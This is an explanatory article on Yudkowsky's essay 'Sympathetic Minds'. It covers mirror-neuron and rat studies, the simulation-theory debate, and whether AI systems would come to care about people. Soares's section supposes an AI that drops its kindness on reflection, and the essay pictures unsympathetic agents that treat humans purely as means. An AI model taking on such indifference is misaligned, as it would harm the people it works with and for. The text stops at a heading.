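# Yudkowsky's "Sympathetic Minds" and why empathy should not be expected from AI

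## What the essay claims and where it comes from

*Sympathetic Minds* is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 19 January 2009 about how minds understand one another and why some care about each other. Yudkowsky is an American artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the EA Forum's page on him. He argues that people grasp what others think and feel by using their own brains as models, that evolution turned this way of predicting into shared feeling, and that a machine could predict people without using itself as a model or sharing their feelings. If he is right, an AI could understand a person's suffering in detail without caring about it.

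### Publication

The essay first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog on human reasoning where Yudkowsky wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson. GreaterWrong's *Original Sequences*, an index of the posts he wrote between 2006 and 2009, lists it as fourteenth of 26 in a series called "Fun Theory". The series is about what would make a future worth living in, including how much novelty and challenge people need and whether a very long life would become dull. Yudkowsky was posting almost daily at the time, and GreaterWrong's archive dates "In Praise of Boredom" to 18 January, "Sympathetic Minds" to the 19th and "Interpersonal Entanglement" to the 20th.

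In an earlier post on boredom, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, though he admits that making any such list is a fool's errand. He suggests that losing just one of them would destroy most of the value of the future, and that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved all three. "Sympathetic Minds" explains why he puts sympathy first.

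Yudkowsky had also made the same kind of argument about boredom a day earlier, and it is easier to follow there. Any agent has to divide its effort between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one. Boredom pushes people to keep looking, and they have come to value novelty for its own sake. A different sort of agent could search for as long as searching was worthwhile, then repeat the best method forever without discomfort. Boredom is therefore a human solution to a problem that every agent has, and other agents may solve it differently. "Sympathetic Minds" applies this reasoning to the problem of understanding other minds.

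*Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a 2015 ebook of Yudkowsky's collected writing, reprinted the essay. It appears in the fifth of the ebook's six parts, *Mere Goodness*, which has its own page on the AI Alignment Forum and deals with the relation between moral theory and moral practice. Within that part, Read the Sequences lists it as number 13 of 17 in the *Value Theory Sequence*. Most of the essays that surrounded it in "Fun Theory" are gone, and the essays around it now discuss where human values come from and whether other minds would have to share them. The text hardly changed, apart from small grammar corrections.

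### Empathy and sympathy

Yudkowsky uses "empathy" to mean predicting what another person will think, feel or do by putting one's own brain into a similar state and observing what follows. He had earlier called this "empathic inference", and he connects it with mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. Empathy in this sense doesn't imply goodwill, because the predictions are as useful for bluffing an opponent at cards as for comforting a friend.

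Sympathy means being pleased when someone else is pleased, and hurt when they are hurt. Yudkowsky places it "beyond the realm of prediction into the realm of reinforcement", where reinforcement is the effect of reward and punishment on what a creature does next. The shared feeling changes what a person seeks. Someone who is hurt by a companion's pain has a motive to end it, and will tend to seek out situations in which the companion is content.

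A torturer can have empathy without sympathy. He needs to judge which threat will frighten the prisoner most, how long the pain will remain bearable and whether a collapse is genuine. He may work this out accurately by imagining himself in the prisoner's place, yet carry on because he doesn't treat the imagined pain as a reason to stop. A torturer who winced along with the prisoner and had to steel himself would have some sympathy too, but other motives would outweigh it. When a reader remarked that the unfeeling agent in the essay sounded like a human sociopath, Yudkowsky suggested, roughly, that sociopaths have empathy but lack sympathy.

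Psychologists use the terms differently. They tend to treat "empathy" as a broad term and distinguish kinds of it, and many reserve "sympathy" for concern that need not involve shared feeling.

| Psychologists' term | Usual meaning | Nearest match in Yudkowsky's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | Working out what another person thinks or feels | Empathy, though cognitive empathy also includes working it out by reasoning, without self-imitation |
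| Affective empathy | Feeling something like what another person feels, while knowing that the feeling began with them | Sympathy, if the feeling also changes what one seeks |
| Emotional contagion | Catching another's mood, often without noticing where it came from, as when one crying baby sets off others | An ingredient of sympathy that requires no prediction |
| Compassion, or empathic concern | Concern for someone who is suffering and a wish to help, with or without sharing the suffering | Sympathy in its motive, though the shared feeling may be absent |

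The mismatch has confused readers. Less Wrong, the discussion site that later took over Yudkowsky's posts, ran a series in which members reread them. Under *[SEQ RERUN] Sympathetic Minds*, one commenter said they had learned almost the reverse of his definitions. To them, empathy meant feeling what someone else feels, and sympathy meant knowing that the other person feels bad, and caring, without feeling bad oneself. They tried to sympathize rather than empathize with coworkers, to stay friendly without becoming drained. They thought their young daughter was strong in empathy but weak in sympathy, because she disliked anyone being upset but had little idea yet of what people care about. In Yudkowsky's terms, she has a good deal of sympathy and not much empathy. Another reader understood the words the same way as the commenter.

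Most of this disagreement comes from using words differently, but Yudkowsky's scheme has no name for the commenter's attitude to coworkers, which is to care about them without sharing their distress. The essay does discuss something similar, an abstract desire that one's relatives get what they want. Yudkowsky explains why he thinks evolution worked differently, but he never treats such a desire as incoherent. A mind could therefore lack sympathy, as he defines it, and still want things to go well for others.

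A third participant in the same discussion asked whether the commenter's looser definition would make people sympathetic to a crop whose health they protect, since it only requires knowing how something is faring and caring about the result. Yudkowsky's definition excludes the crop because a farmer shares no feelings with it and values its health for the harvest. This matters for his argument because an AI might look after people in the same way.

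### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky writes informally, answering questions from an imagined reader as he goes. In order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. People predict other people by self-imitation. A brain is too complicated for anyone to work out from scratch, so each person uses their own as a stand-in for someone else's.
2. Evolution built shared feeling on top of this. Human ancestors already mirrored one another's states, and a small further change made those states pleasant or painful to the one doing the mirroring, which led them to help relatives and keep allies.
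3. Self-imitation is not the only way to predict a mind. An AI could construct a separate model of a person, as it might of any other complicated system.
4. A mind that predicts people through separate models has no need to enter into their states, and so has no reason to share their feelings.
5. Nobody should therefore assume that an AI will have sympathy because it is intelligent, or because it understands people well.

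The essay's claims about how people predict one another, and how that grew into caring, belong to neuroscience and evolutionary biology. Yudkowsky covers the evidence briefly, citing direct recordings of mirror neurons in primates and brain imaging in humans. His claim that software can model a person without imitating one is about engineering. He argued for it in 2009 from the differences between computers and brains, when no AI system could model people well enough to test it.

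### How strong the conclusion is

Yudkowsky concludes that intelligence does not bring sympathy with it by default. According to a Less Wrong wiki summary reproduced in the rerun post, the human form of sympathy should not be expected in an "arbitrary" expected utility maximizer. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that picks the action whose possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, score highest on some fixed measure. "Arbitrary" means that the measure could be almost anything and that nobody chose it to produce sympathy. According to the summary, "most" such agents, though not necessarily all, would treat the other agents around them as complex systems to model or optimize.

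The five steps do not show that a machine could not have sympathy. Engineers might deliberately build it in, or a machine might turn out to predict people by something like self-imitation, in which case the fourth step would not apply to it. Yudkowsky also thinks a significant fraction of intelligent alien species might have sympathy, because mirror neurons evolved once and could evolve again. His expectation depends more on a mind's history than on whether it is biological, so a biological alien might lack sympathy too.

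Yudkowsky also held that a mind without sympathy could treat people well. When a reader asked whether a safe AI would need its satisfaction tied to human happiness, he replied that the "Friendly AI" he had in mind would not feel sympathy at all. It would pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He regarded human sympathy as only one way of being friendly, and not the most reliable one. On this view, an AI's good conduct has to come from the goals its makers give it. He was arguing against the hope that they could be careless about those goals because a sufficiently clever machine would come to feel for people anyway.

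### Trading partners who could never be friends

Yudkowsky closes by asking what dealings people could have with an alien species that lacked sympathy. Trade is possible, but he doubts there would be much to exchange, since stars and similar resources are much the same everywhere. The aliens might sign treaties and keep them out of a calculated fear of reprisal. They might even cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

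Cooperation of this sort does not require the players to like each other. If they expect to meet again, the prospect of being punished later for defecting may be enough. In his replies to readers, Yudkowsky suggested that even in a single round, an agent with no sympathy might cooperate with a partner it believed could predict its decision, because such a partner would foresee a defection and defect in return. He also thought that unsympathetic aliens might well develop an instinct for keeping promises. In the ebook, "Sympathetic Minds" comes straight after "The True Prisoner's Dilemma", which sets humanity against an opponent that cares only about paperclips, so that the reader cannot add concern for the other side to the payoffs.

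Yudkowsky rules out friendship with the aliens. They would regard people purely as means to an end and would "never shed a tear for us, nor smile for our joys". They would treat their own kind the same way and not feel that anything was missing, unlike a human enemy, who may hate the other side but loves his comrades. A treaty with them that rests on fear of reprisal is safe for as long as the fear lasts, and an observer could not tell from years of punctual compliance alone whether they had any other reason to keep it.

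In the essay's last sentence, Yudkowsky calls such aliens "varelse, not ramen". He took the words from Orson Scott Card's science fiction novel *Speaker for the Dead* (1986), in which people rank strangers by how foreign they are. The ranking, quoted in *Communities and otherness* on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, begins with humans from another city or country, followed by humans from another world. Next is the raman (plural "ramen"), a member of another species whom people recognize as human. Last is the varelse, the true alien, with whom no conversation is possible.

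Yudkowsky uses "ramen" and "varelse" differently from Card. In *In Praise of Boredom* he had complained that nobody, including Card, defined the two words well, and had suggested that, roughly, ramen are aliens people can get along with and varelse are aliens with whom there is no point in trying. For him the difference lies in how the alien's mind works. A passage at the opening of Card's *Speaker for the Dead* places it "not in the creature judged, but in the creature judging", and the plots support this. According to *Hierarchy of Foreignness* on the Ender's Game Wiki, a fan reference, humans first class the insect-like Formics as varelse, but change their minds when they learn that the Formics had not realized humans were sentient and deeply regretted the killing. The Pequeninos, a forest species, lose their standing as ramen when they kill two scientists, and regain it among the local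 colonists when the colonists discover that the killings were meant as an honor.

Card's test is whether conversation is possible, so aliens who negotiate treaties ought to count as ramen. Yudkowsky classes them as varelse because talking to them would never reveal that they regretted their actions or meant to honor anyone by them.

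## How people predict other minds, and how a machine could do it differently

### Empathic inference

In *Humans in Funny Suits* (Read the Sequences, 2008), Yudkowsky complains that science fiction fills space with aliens who think like modern English speakers. He thinks this happens because people predict other minds by using their own brains as a stand-in. They do so, he says, because without one, even a scientist would need lifetimes to understand a brain.

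Suppose a stranger shouts at a woman in the street about religion. She gathers from his face and words that he is angry and thinks she is godless. Her brain then sets up a faint copy of that anger and belief, which Yudkowsky calls a "shadow" of the other mind. Her own machinery for anger runs on this copy and produces the expectation that someone in this state would want to hurt her. She need not be angry herself, ask in words what he wants, or know how anger works.

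Yudkowsky argues that people can use their own minds to predict others whose moods and beliefs differ from theirs, as long as the underlying machinery is the same. He thinks this machinery has to be much the same in all humans, because sexual reproduction mixes the parents' genes and complex parts of different designs would not fit together. Human ancestors had no other kind of mind to model in detail, so the method only had to work on humans.

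Empathy fails as a way to predict a mind with an emotion the observer lacks, because the observer's brain can't enter that state. Yudkowsky imagines an alien with no sense of humor who watches the Marx Brothers and can't understand why anyone would seek out the experience. A human trying to predict the alien would do no better. Natural selection is a more extreme case, since it builds complicated creatures without feeling anything. Biologists long fought to stop one another from reasoning about evolution as if it were a person, and Yudkowsky says he has been fighting the same habit in discussions of AI.

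### What researchers have recorded

"Sympathetic Minds" links this method to mirror neurons, which were near the height of their fame in 2009. Vittorio Gallese and Giacomo Rizzolatti came across them at the University of Parma in 1991, according to Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024). They were recording cells in a movement-planning area of the macaque brain that fired when a monkey grasped an object, and found that the same cells fired when Gallese picked up the objects to show the monkey. The match between performed and observed actions was often loose. In the early studies, only about 30% of mirror neurons responded to the same action done in the same way, such as a grip between finger and thumb, according to Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues' *Mirror neurons 30 years later* (2022).

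The human evidence was indirect when Yudkowsky wrote. *Sensorimotor cortex as a critical component of an 'extended' mirror neuron system* (2008) lists the main kinds. In one experiment, a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex produced a stronger muscle response in people watching someone act than in people watching for a light to dim. In another, blood flow increased in a region resembling the one in monkeys, both when people performed an action and when they watched it. Such measurements pool the activity of very large numbers of cells, so they cannot show whether any single cell is active in both cases.

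*Single-Neuron Responses in Humans during Execution and Observation of Actions* (Mukamel, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2010) reported the first direct recordings. The researchers recorded 1,177 cells in 21 patients who had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons. The patients watched hands grasping and faces smiling or frowning on a laptop, and made the same movements when cued by a word on the screen. In a control task they saw the word but kept still, so the researchers could exclude cells that responded only to the word.

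In four brain regions, 68 of 617 cells responded both when the patient performed an action and when the patient saw the same action. That is about 11%, compared with the 5% the researchers expected by chance. Eleven of the 68 fired faster when the patient acted and slower when the patient watched, which might help a brain distinguish its own actions from other people's. But doctors had chosen where the electrodes went, and no electrodes were in the human counterparts of the areas where such cells had been found in monkeys. The study therefore showed that humans have cells with this property, but it did not show that they have them in the areas where the theory had placed them.

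### Where mirror neurons come from

The essay treats mirror neurons as something that evolution produced once and might produce again on another planet. Heyes (2010), in *Mesmerising mirror neurons*, argues that they form through ordinary associative learning, the process by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal for food, and that evolution did not produce them as such. On her account, an infant starts with some neurons that respond to the sight of actions and others that control movement. When the infant watches its own hand close, both sets are active at nearly the same time, and learning links them. Being imitated by adults has the same effect, as do dancing and sport later on.

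Her best evidence is that training can reverse how the human mirror system responds. It normally responds more to the sight of hand movements than foot movements. After people practiced moving their hands while watching feet, and their feet while watching hands, it responded more to foot movements. If the system for matching actions were inborn, an hour or so of contrary experience should not reverse its response so easily.

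Bonini and colleagues, who include Gallese, regard the question as open. They point to monkeys with a genetic variant that learn associations normally but lack the usual neurons responding to others' actions in the medial frontal cortex. This suggests that genes lay down part of the structure and experience adjusts it. Nobody has yet recorded single neurons early enough in life to settle the question.

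Heyes's account does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument. If she is right, any species that learns by association and can watch itself move might acquire mirror neurons. Associative learning is widespread among animals, so aliens with mirror neurons would be more likely than he supposed. But having mirror neurons would not mean that a species' brain had evolved to understand others.

### What they are for

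The bolder claim in the early literature was that mirror neurons let an observer understand what someone else is doing and why. The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok tested a version of this claim on speech. If the same mechanism produces and understands speech, damaging it should destroy both abilities. Hickok collected studies of patients with damage to speech-producing areas of the brain and found that they could still understand speech.

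A decade later, Heyes and Catmur (2022), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, reviewed evidence from brain scans, patients and brain stimulation. They concluded that mirror-neuron areas help people tell one type of grip from another and copy body movements, but not work out what someone intends. Inferring intentions from movements is difficult partly because one movement can serve many purposes. Someone reaching for a cup may be about to drink from it or clear it away, so copying the reach inside one's own brain need not reveal the reason for it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes a possible answer in recent work, which found that people move slightly differently depending on what they mean to do next.

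Dolan (2026), in *Scientists just settled a decades-old debate about the brain's mirror neurons*, reports on recordings from 433 neurons in two macaques, 285 of which fired during both grasping and watching. Single cells rarely behaved the same way in both conditions, but the activity of the whole group partly overlapped and followed the speed and shape of the moving hand. Vassilis Raos, one of the researchers, cautions that this does not establish what the cells contribute to understanding others.

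Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions*, recorded brain activity in two paralyzed people as they either intended hand actions or watched them on video. In the motor cortex, 45% of the recorded units responded when the participants intended an action and only 11% when they watched one. In an area of the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, 46% responded to intended actions and 26% to watched ones.

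The researchers then had one participant intend one action while a video showed another. When he could ignore the video, they could not tell from the recordings of his parietal area which action it showed. When he knew he would have to answer a question about the video, they could identify the action with 53% accuracy, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The study had only two participants, and neither could move their hands. Still, the result suggests that his brain represented the other person's action when he needed the information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain mirrors whatever it sees.

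### Simulation or theory

Philosophers and psychologists had debated empathic inference for decades under the name "simulation theory." The theory holds that people understand others mainly by using their own minds as a model, and less by drawing on a body of knowledge about minds. In *Mirroring, Mindreading, and Simulation*, Goldman argues that mirroring accounts for only some simple kinds of mind-reading, and that simulation also includes deliberate acts of imagination that do not depend on mirroring. Simulation theory could therefore be right even if the previous section's doubts about mirror neurons are justified.

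On the rival view, people predict minds using an informal theory of how they work, much as they use an informal theory of how objects move. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, argues for this view by pointing to the mistakes people make. In her example, many people wrongly predict that an inner tube shooting off the end of a spiral waterslide will keep curving through the air. Someone who slid a toy tube down a scale model might also misjudge the landing spot, but their errors would scatter on both sides of the right answer. Errors that all lean one way suggest that people are applying a mistaken rule.

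Her clearest psychological example is an experiment by Ted Ruffman. A child and an adult sit in front of two dishes, one holding red and green beads and the other only yellow ones. Both watch as someone moves a bead from the red-and-green dish into a bag, keeping the bead hidden from view. The child knows the bead is green, but the adult does not. When asked what color the adult thinks it is, four-year-olds overwhelmingly answer red. None of them say yellow, so they are not guessing. They seem to follow a rule that someone who doesn't know must be wrong.

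Simulationists usually reply that a good simulation gives bad answers when it starts from bad inputs. This explains some errors well. People often assume that others know what they know, as one would expect if they forgot to exclude their own knowledge from the simulation. Saxe accepts that case but argues that the reply doesn't explain the children's answers about the beads. A child who forgot to set aside her own knowledge would answer green, and one who succeeded would say that the adult doesn't know, so neither would answer red.

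Saxe allows that a mixed account could explain all the errors. People might use a theory of mind to choose the inputs to a simulation and correct its outputs. She also accepts that mirroring may help with simple actions and with basic emotions such as fear and disgust, but she disputes that it explains how people reason about beliefs. Reading stories about what characters believe engages different brain regions from the mirror system.

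This counts against the essay's claim that humans can make sense of another brain *only* by forcing their own to imitate it. Yudkowsky reached that claim by imagining someone who had to build a theory of the brain from nothing. The theory Saxe describes is cruder and easier to acquire, since children may be born with some of its concepts and can learn the rest by watching and listening to people. The essay's argument only requires that people reuse their own mental machinery to some degree, especially for feelings, which is where Saxe concedes most.

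Her argument even supports Yudkowsky's next step. If a four-year-old can predict an adult's belief from a rule, even a poor one, then humans can already predict a mind without imitating it.

### Running a separate model

Yudkowsky argues in "Sympathetic Minds" that an AI could predict a person entirely with a separate model, leaving its own state alone. As he puts it, "You don't need to become your shoes to understand your shoes." His argument rests on a difference in hardware. A person who walks into a dark room cannot switch the visual cortex over to hearing and then back when the lights come on, but a program can stop processing images, use the spare computing power for sound, and switch back a moment later. In the same way, an AI could start up a separate model when it wanted to predict someone, and that model might use quite different algorithms, chosen to suit a human.

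This argument combines two kinds of separation. First, a machine might model people using different machinery from what it uses to run itself. Second, it might keep the results apart, so that predicting someone else's anger never alters the machine's own state. An AI could have the second without the first by running a copy of itself with different settings and reading the result. Human brains also have some of the second, since people can usually tell an imagined quarrel from a real one, but they use the same tissue for both.

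The essay doesn't explain where the machine's model of a person would come from. If human brains are too complex for people to work out from scratch, a machine would need either much greater ability or a lot of evidence about how people behave. Yudkowsky assumed an agent that understood intelligence in the abstract, but the systems that came to predict people well did so by learning from enormous amounts of human writing.

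### Language models as predictors of people

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and much of what people write depends on what someone believes or feels. Suppose one character in a story moves a key while another is out of the room. To continue the story well, a model has to account for where the absent character thinks the key is.

The writing also contains people's mistakes, so a model that learns to predict it does not have to work out what an ideally rational person would do and then adjust. If the training text included enough four-year-olds' answers about the beads, a model could learn to predict that a child will say "red" without making the mistake itself.

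A right answer about the key would be weak evidence on its own, because psychologists have published many stories of this kind, and a model trained on them might reproduce the answer from similar text.

Everyday use of language models still supports the claim about ability in the third step of Yudkowsky's argument. A machine with no childhood, body or human ancestry can predict a good deal of what people think and feel. For example, a user can describe a quarrel with a friend and get a plausible account of what the friend believes and feels. How the model does this is less clear, because it doesn't neatly fit either of Yudkowsky's descriptions.

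One reason to call a language model's predictions about people separate modeling is that the network learned about people from the outside, as it learned about chemistry or chess. It can continue a furious letter and then a cheerful one, and it need not have a temper of its own that it adjusts to match each writer. A developer can also give a fresh copy a description of one person and ask what that person will do, while the copy that will use the answer continues its own work. This is close to the "separate mind-instance" in "Sympathetic Minds", although both copies use the same algorithm.

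Within a single copy, though, there is no separate program for modeling people. The same network predicts what an angry customer would write and produces the assistant's reply. In empathic inference, a human starts with a self and uses it to predict others, but a language model first learned to predict other people's text, and its developers then trained it further, shaping something like a self out of that ability. The assistant and the model's predictions of other people may therefore share a good deal of machinery, which Yudkowsky did not expect of an AI in 2009. Test scores cannot show how much they share, so finding out requires looking inside each network.

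## How prediction turned into caring in humans, and whether that happens by default

Knowing that someone is in pain does not by itself give a person any reason to help. In "Sympathetic Minds", Yudkowsky suggests that human ancestors first came to have such a reason with their relatives. A mother who wants her child to eat will feed it, but if she winces whenever the child winces, she will also pull out thorns, chase off dogs and keep it warm at night. This one simple urge produces many kinds of help. It would have spread, whether or not mothers knew why, because what relatives wanted was usually related to surviving and having children.

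Evolution might instead have produced an abstract desire that relatives get what they want, with no shared feeling. Yudkowsky thinks that would have been harder, because the brain would have needed a definition of "wanting" that applied to other creatures. Natural selection keeps small changes that help immediately. Because brains already used themselves to model others, he thinks shared feeling was the easier change.

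The same feeling then helped people keep allies. Yudkowsky thinks the most formidable human is usually the one who can call on the most friends. He mentions Tit for Tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, and suggests that human evolution elaborated on it to take account of reputation. Vampire bats give blood to hungry companions and receive blood in return, but an urge that specific leads to only one kind of favor. Someone who smiles and winces along with friends will find many ways to please them and will avoid angering them.

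Yudkowsky also suspects that human sympathy is on by default. Some cultures help strangers and others eat them, and he guesses that the cultures that eat strangers are the ones that need an explicit rule. People can kill their enemies without qualms, but someone who has taken no side in a war winces at a photograph of a dead child, whatever the caption says. He admits he knows little anthropology, and he cites no studies for these claims.

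### Whether other minds would take the same route

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended the argument in "Niceness is unnatural" (2022). The essay responds to the hope that AIs trained among other agents would become kind for the same reasons humans did. Some evidence supports this hope, since sociopathy has not taken over the human population and people are good at spotting partners who don't really care about them.

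Soares replies that kindness was only one way to win allies, and that a reputation for honesty or a mind that others could easily read might also have won them. Many details of human kindness could also have turned out differently, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating people notice. He finds it plausible that humans model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, which would make it easy for imagined pain to trigger real pain. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or might spread its work over many unrelated parts.

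Soares's most distinctive claim is that kindness might not survive an AI's reflection on its own goals. Suppose an AI notices that it is kind to a smiling person on its camera but indifferent to people it can't see. A human who noticed this might try to care about the unseen people too, but the AI might resolve the inconsistency by dropping kindness. Soares concedes that each such example is implausible, but argues that small differences in how a mind settles its internal conflicts can produce large differences in what it does. One reader replied that an agent that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would avoid conclusions that would foreseeably destroy that value. That seems right for a settled value, but the reader agreed that getting a value to settle in this way would not be trivial.

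Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) revise the evolutionary story in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that early humans developed a special mode for pretending to be someone else, which helped them tell friends from likely traitors. In their account, wincing when someone dropped a rock on his toe began as a side effect, because this mode was not fully separate from people's own feelings. Yudkowsky's 2009 version instead described a further change that selection favored because it led people to help.

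They argue that AI training lacks this shortcut because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, does not start with a humanlike brain that it can reuse to model humans. An AI can't work out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining its own, because it has no toes and no nerves that signal pain. This argument is strongest at the start of training, before developers have used a language model's ability to predict people to give it a character of its own.

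The 2025 text also gives culture a larger role. Yudkowsky and Soares say the Christian belief that God made all people helped end most slavery, and they conclude that concern for strangers depended on the course of history as well as on genes. They would be saddened but not shocked if humans met alien species and only 1 percent of them cared about outsiders.

### Millidge's case for sympathy by default

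If wincing at another's pain began as a side effect of predicting what they feel, other learning systems might develop the same response. Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that they would. By "empathy" he means responding to another's feelings as if they were one's own, which Yudkowsky calls sympathy.

Millidge starts from the fact that a brain receives rewards and punishments through a few simple signals but can encounter an almost endless variety of situations. It therefore needs a learned reward model, which estimates from experience how good or bad a new situation will be. This model works from the descriptions that the brain's world model supplies, and an efficient world model reuses its concepts. Unrelated concepts for "my burned hand" and "your burned hand" would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience. So when a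 creature sees another burn its hand, much of the description matches its own past burns, and its reward model rates the situation as bad. This reaction is spillover, and on Millidge's view it needs no special adaptation.

The theory predicts that nearly all mammals have at least some sympathy, and that sympathy is stronger toward creatures that resemble the observer. It also predicts that people who lack sympathy will have broader trouble learning from reward and punishment, which Millidge says is true of psychopaths. Evolution can strengthen or suppress the basic response. Millidge cites a brain-recording study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents, who at first responded to both groups and then suppressed the response to the other group. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that sympathy is on until something switches it off.

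Millidge excludes pure utility maximizers such as AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect planner, from his argument. AIXI can evaluate any situation directly, so it never has to guess its value from similar ones, and it could fully simulate a person's distress while feeling nothing. He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky about the kind of agent the essay describes. But he thinks real AIs may well use learned reward models, which could give them some concern for people.

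### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who studies human social instincts for what they might teach AI designers, thinks spillover would quickly disappear. *Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) compares the spillover to confusing tofu with feta. Because they look alike, a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta, but the first bite shows whether they do, and adults have separate opinions about the two.

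Eating tofu and watching a friend eat tofu are similar, but only eating it fills the observer's stomach. If the reward model treats the friend's lunch as rewarding, it predicts a reward that never comes, and learning corrects the mistake. The world model must already distinguish the two cases, since they have different consequences. Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, and that thoughts about one's own happiness and a friend's will always share some concepts. But he denies that these shared concepts keep producing shared motivation.

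A small calculation illustrates both positions. The numbers are invented, and a real brain is far more complicated. Suppose a reward model looks at two features, "pain" and "the pain is mine". Each is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the model multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

predicted reward = (weight on pain × pain) + (weight on mine × mine)

Both weights start at zero, and the creature's own pain brings a reward of −10. If the creature has only felt its own pain, the two features always occur together, so learning changes both weights equally, and each settles at −5. Millidge's spillover then appears in the model's score for another's pain, which is −5 because only the first feature is present.

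Now the creature sees another in pain and receives a reward of 0. Learning removes the error by raising the weight on pain from −5 to 0. The creature's own pain now scores only −5, so the next time it is hurt, learning splits the missing −5 equally between the two weights. The weight on pain becomes −2.5 and the other becomes −7.5, so another's pain now scores −2.5. Each further pair of experiences halves that score, and the weights approach 0 and −10, as Byrnes predicts.

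| What the creature has learned from | Weight on "pain" | Weight on "mine" | Score for own pain | Score for another's pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own pain only | −5 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Own pain, and another's pain with reward 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Own pain, and another's pain with reward −3 | −3 | −7 | −10 | −3 |

Concern can last if another's pain brings a real penalty, as in the last row, because the model then makes no error in scoring that pain as bad. The spillover in the first row is an error, but it could also last if something kept the model from correcting it. The dispute is therefore largely about whether brains contain such a mechanism, and whether evolution had to supply it.

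When Byrnes first raised the objection in 2023, Millidge agreed that strong training would probably remove the effect, and said that people do become less sensitive to suffering they see often. He suggested that where sympathy lasts, the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then issue a real reward or penalty. Byrnes regards this as an evolved mechanism, which is what he had asked for. Millidge still thinks spillover matters because evolution, or an AI's designers, could build on it.

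Another reader argued that a very social species might need no extra mechanism, because other people's well-being often predicts one's own. Byrnes replied that people drop habits once the reasons for them disappear. As a child he was not allowed to drive, and when he was old enough he started without hesitation. Likewise, people who were kind only because it benefited them would stop as soon as it no longer did.

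He accepts that a physical flinch might last longer than a motive. Tensing the stomach takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if a blow follows only 2% of the time, and the brain has little reason to unlearn it. Turning one's life upside down for someone else demands far more.

### What rats do

Millidge cites experiments in which rats give up food to avoid shocking another rat. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues ran a careful version in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (2020). They trained rats to press either of two levers for a sugar pellet and noted which one each rat preferred. Over the next three daily sessions, pressing the preferred lever also shocked a rat in the next compartment for one second.

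Nine of the 24 rats switched away from the lever that shocked a neighbor to a statistically significant degree. When the lever shocked nobody, only one of 14 did. When the neighbor received shocks that had nothing to do with the lever, none of eight did, so distress nearby was not enough to change the rats' choices. The amount of food also mattered. In a separate group, the harmful lever gave two pellets and the harmless one gave one, and three of seven rats switched. When the harmful lever gave three pellets and the harmless one gave one, none of 11 did.

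These rats had all received shocks beforehand. Of 14 others that had not, only two switched, which could be chance. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) offer a possible explanation in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*. When a rat in pain hears itself squeak, its brain may link the sound to the pain. Another rat's squeak would later activate the same cells as its own pain. This resembles Heyes's account of how mirror neurons for actions form.

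Carrillo and colleagues implanted electrodes in 17 rats, in a brain region that is active in humans both when they are in pain and when they see others in pain. Of 59 cells that responded when another rat received a shock, 28 also responded when a laser painfully heated the observer's own skin, and 25 of those 28 did not respond to a tone that the rat had learned to fear. A program trained to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the cells' activity could also estimate the strength of the observer's own pain. When the researchers silenced the region with a drug, rats froze less at the sight of another's shock but just as much at the tone. Silencing it also reduced switching in the lever experiment.

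Alternatively, a squeak may simply warn of danger. *Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats* (2019) proposes that rodents use one another's reactions as evidence of a threat. A rat that has been shocked might then avoid the lever out of fear for itself, and its reward model would have no mistake to correct. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues accept that a selfish motive could explain their results. The cell recordings are some evidence that fear isn't the whole explanation, because more of the shared responses matched the rat's own pain than matched the frightening tone.

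Rats can also tell whether they or another rat will be hurt. In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* (2018), sounds signalled whether pressing a lever for food might lead to a shock, and which rat would receive it. Rats pressed less often when the shock would go to another rat, and far less often when it would go to them. So being able to tell the two cases apart had not removed all concern for the other rat, although these averages cannot show whether that concern was fading.

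These results are good evidence that some rats have sympathy in Yudkowsky's sense, since another rat's pain appears to affect them and changes what they do. But the effect is uneven. Charron, Talbot and Plamondon (2025) report in *Exploring rodent prosociality* that in a later version of the lever task, females were more willing than males to shock another rat for food, though the original found no sex difference. They call for more replication.

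The experiments cannot settle whether sympathy needed its own adaptation, because Millidge and Byrnes both expect to find it in rats. Millidge expects it because rats have learned reward models, and Byrnes because rats are social animals that could have evolved a mechanism for it. Carrillo and colleagues found that the response to another rat's shock weakened between the first five trials and the last five, while the response to the rat's own pain did not. That looks like the fading Byrnes predicts, but the response to the tone also weakened, so the rats may have been getting used to repeated sounds. A better test would follow animals for much longer, in conditions where another's pain never affected them, or would use artificial learners with no evolutionary history.

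### Caring as a small addition

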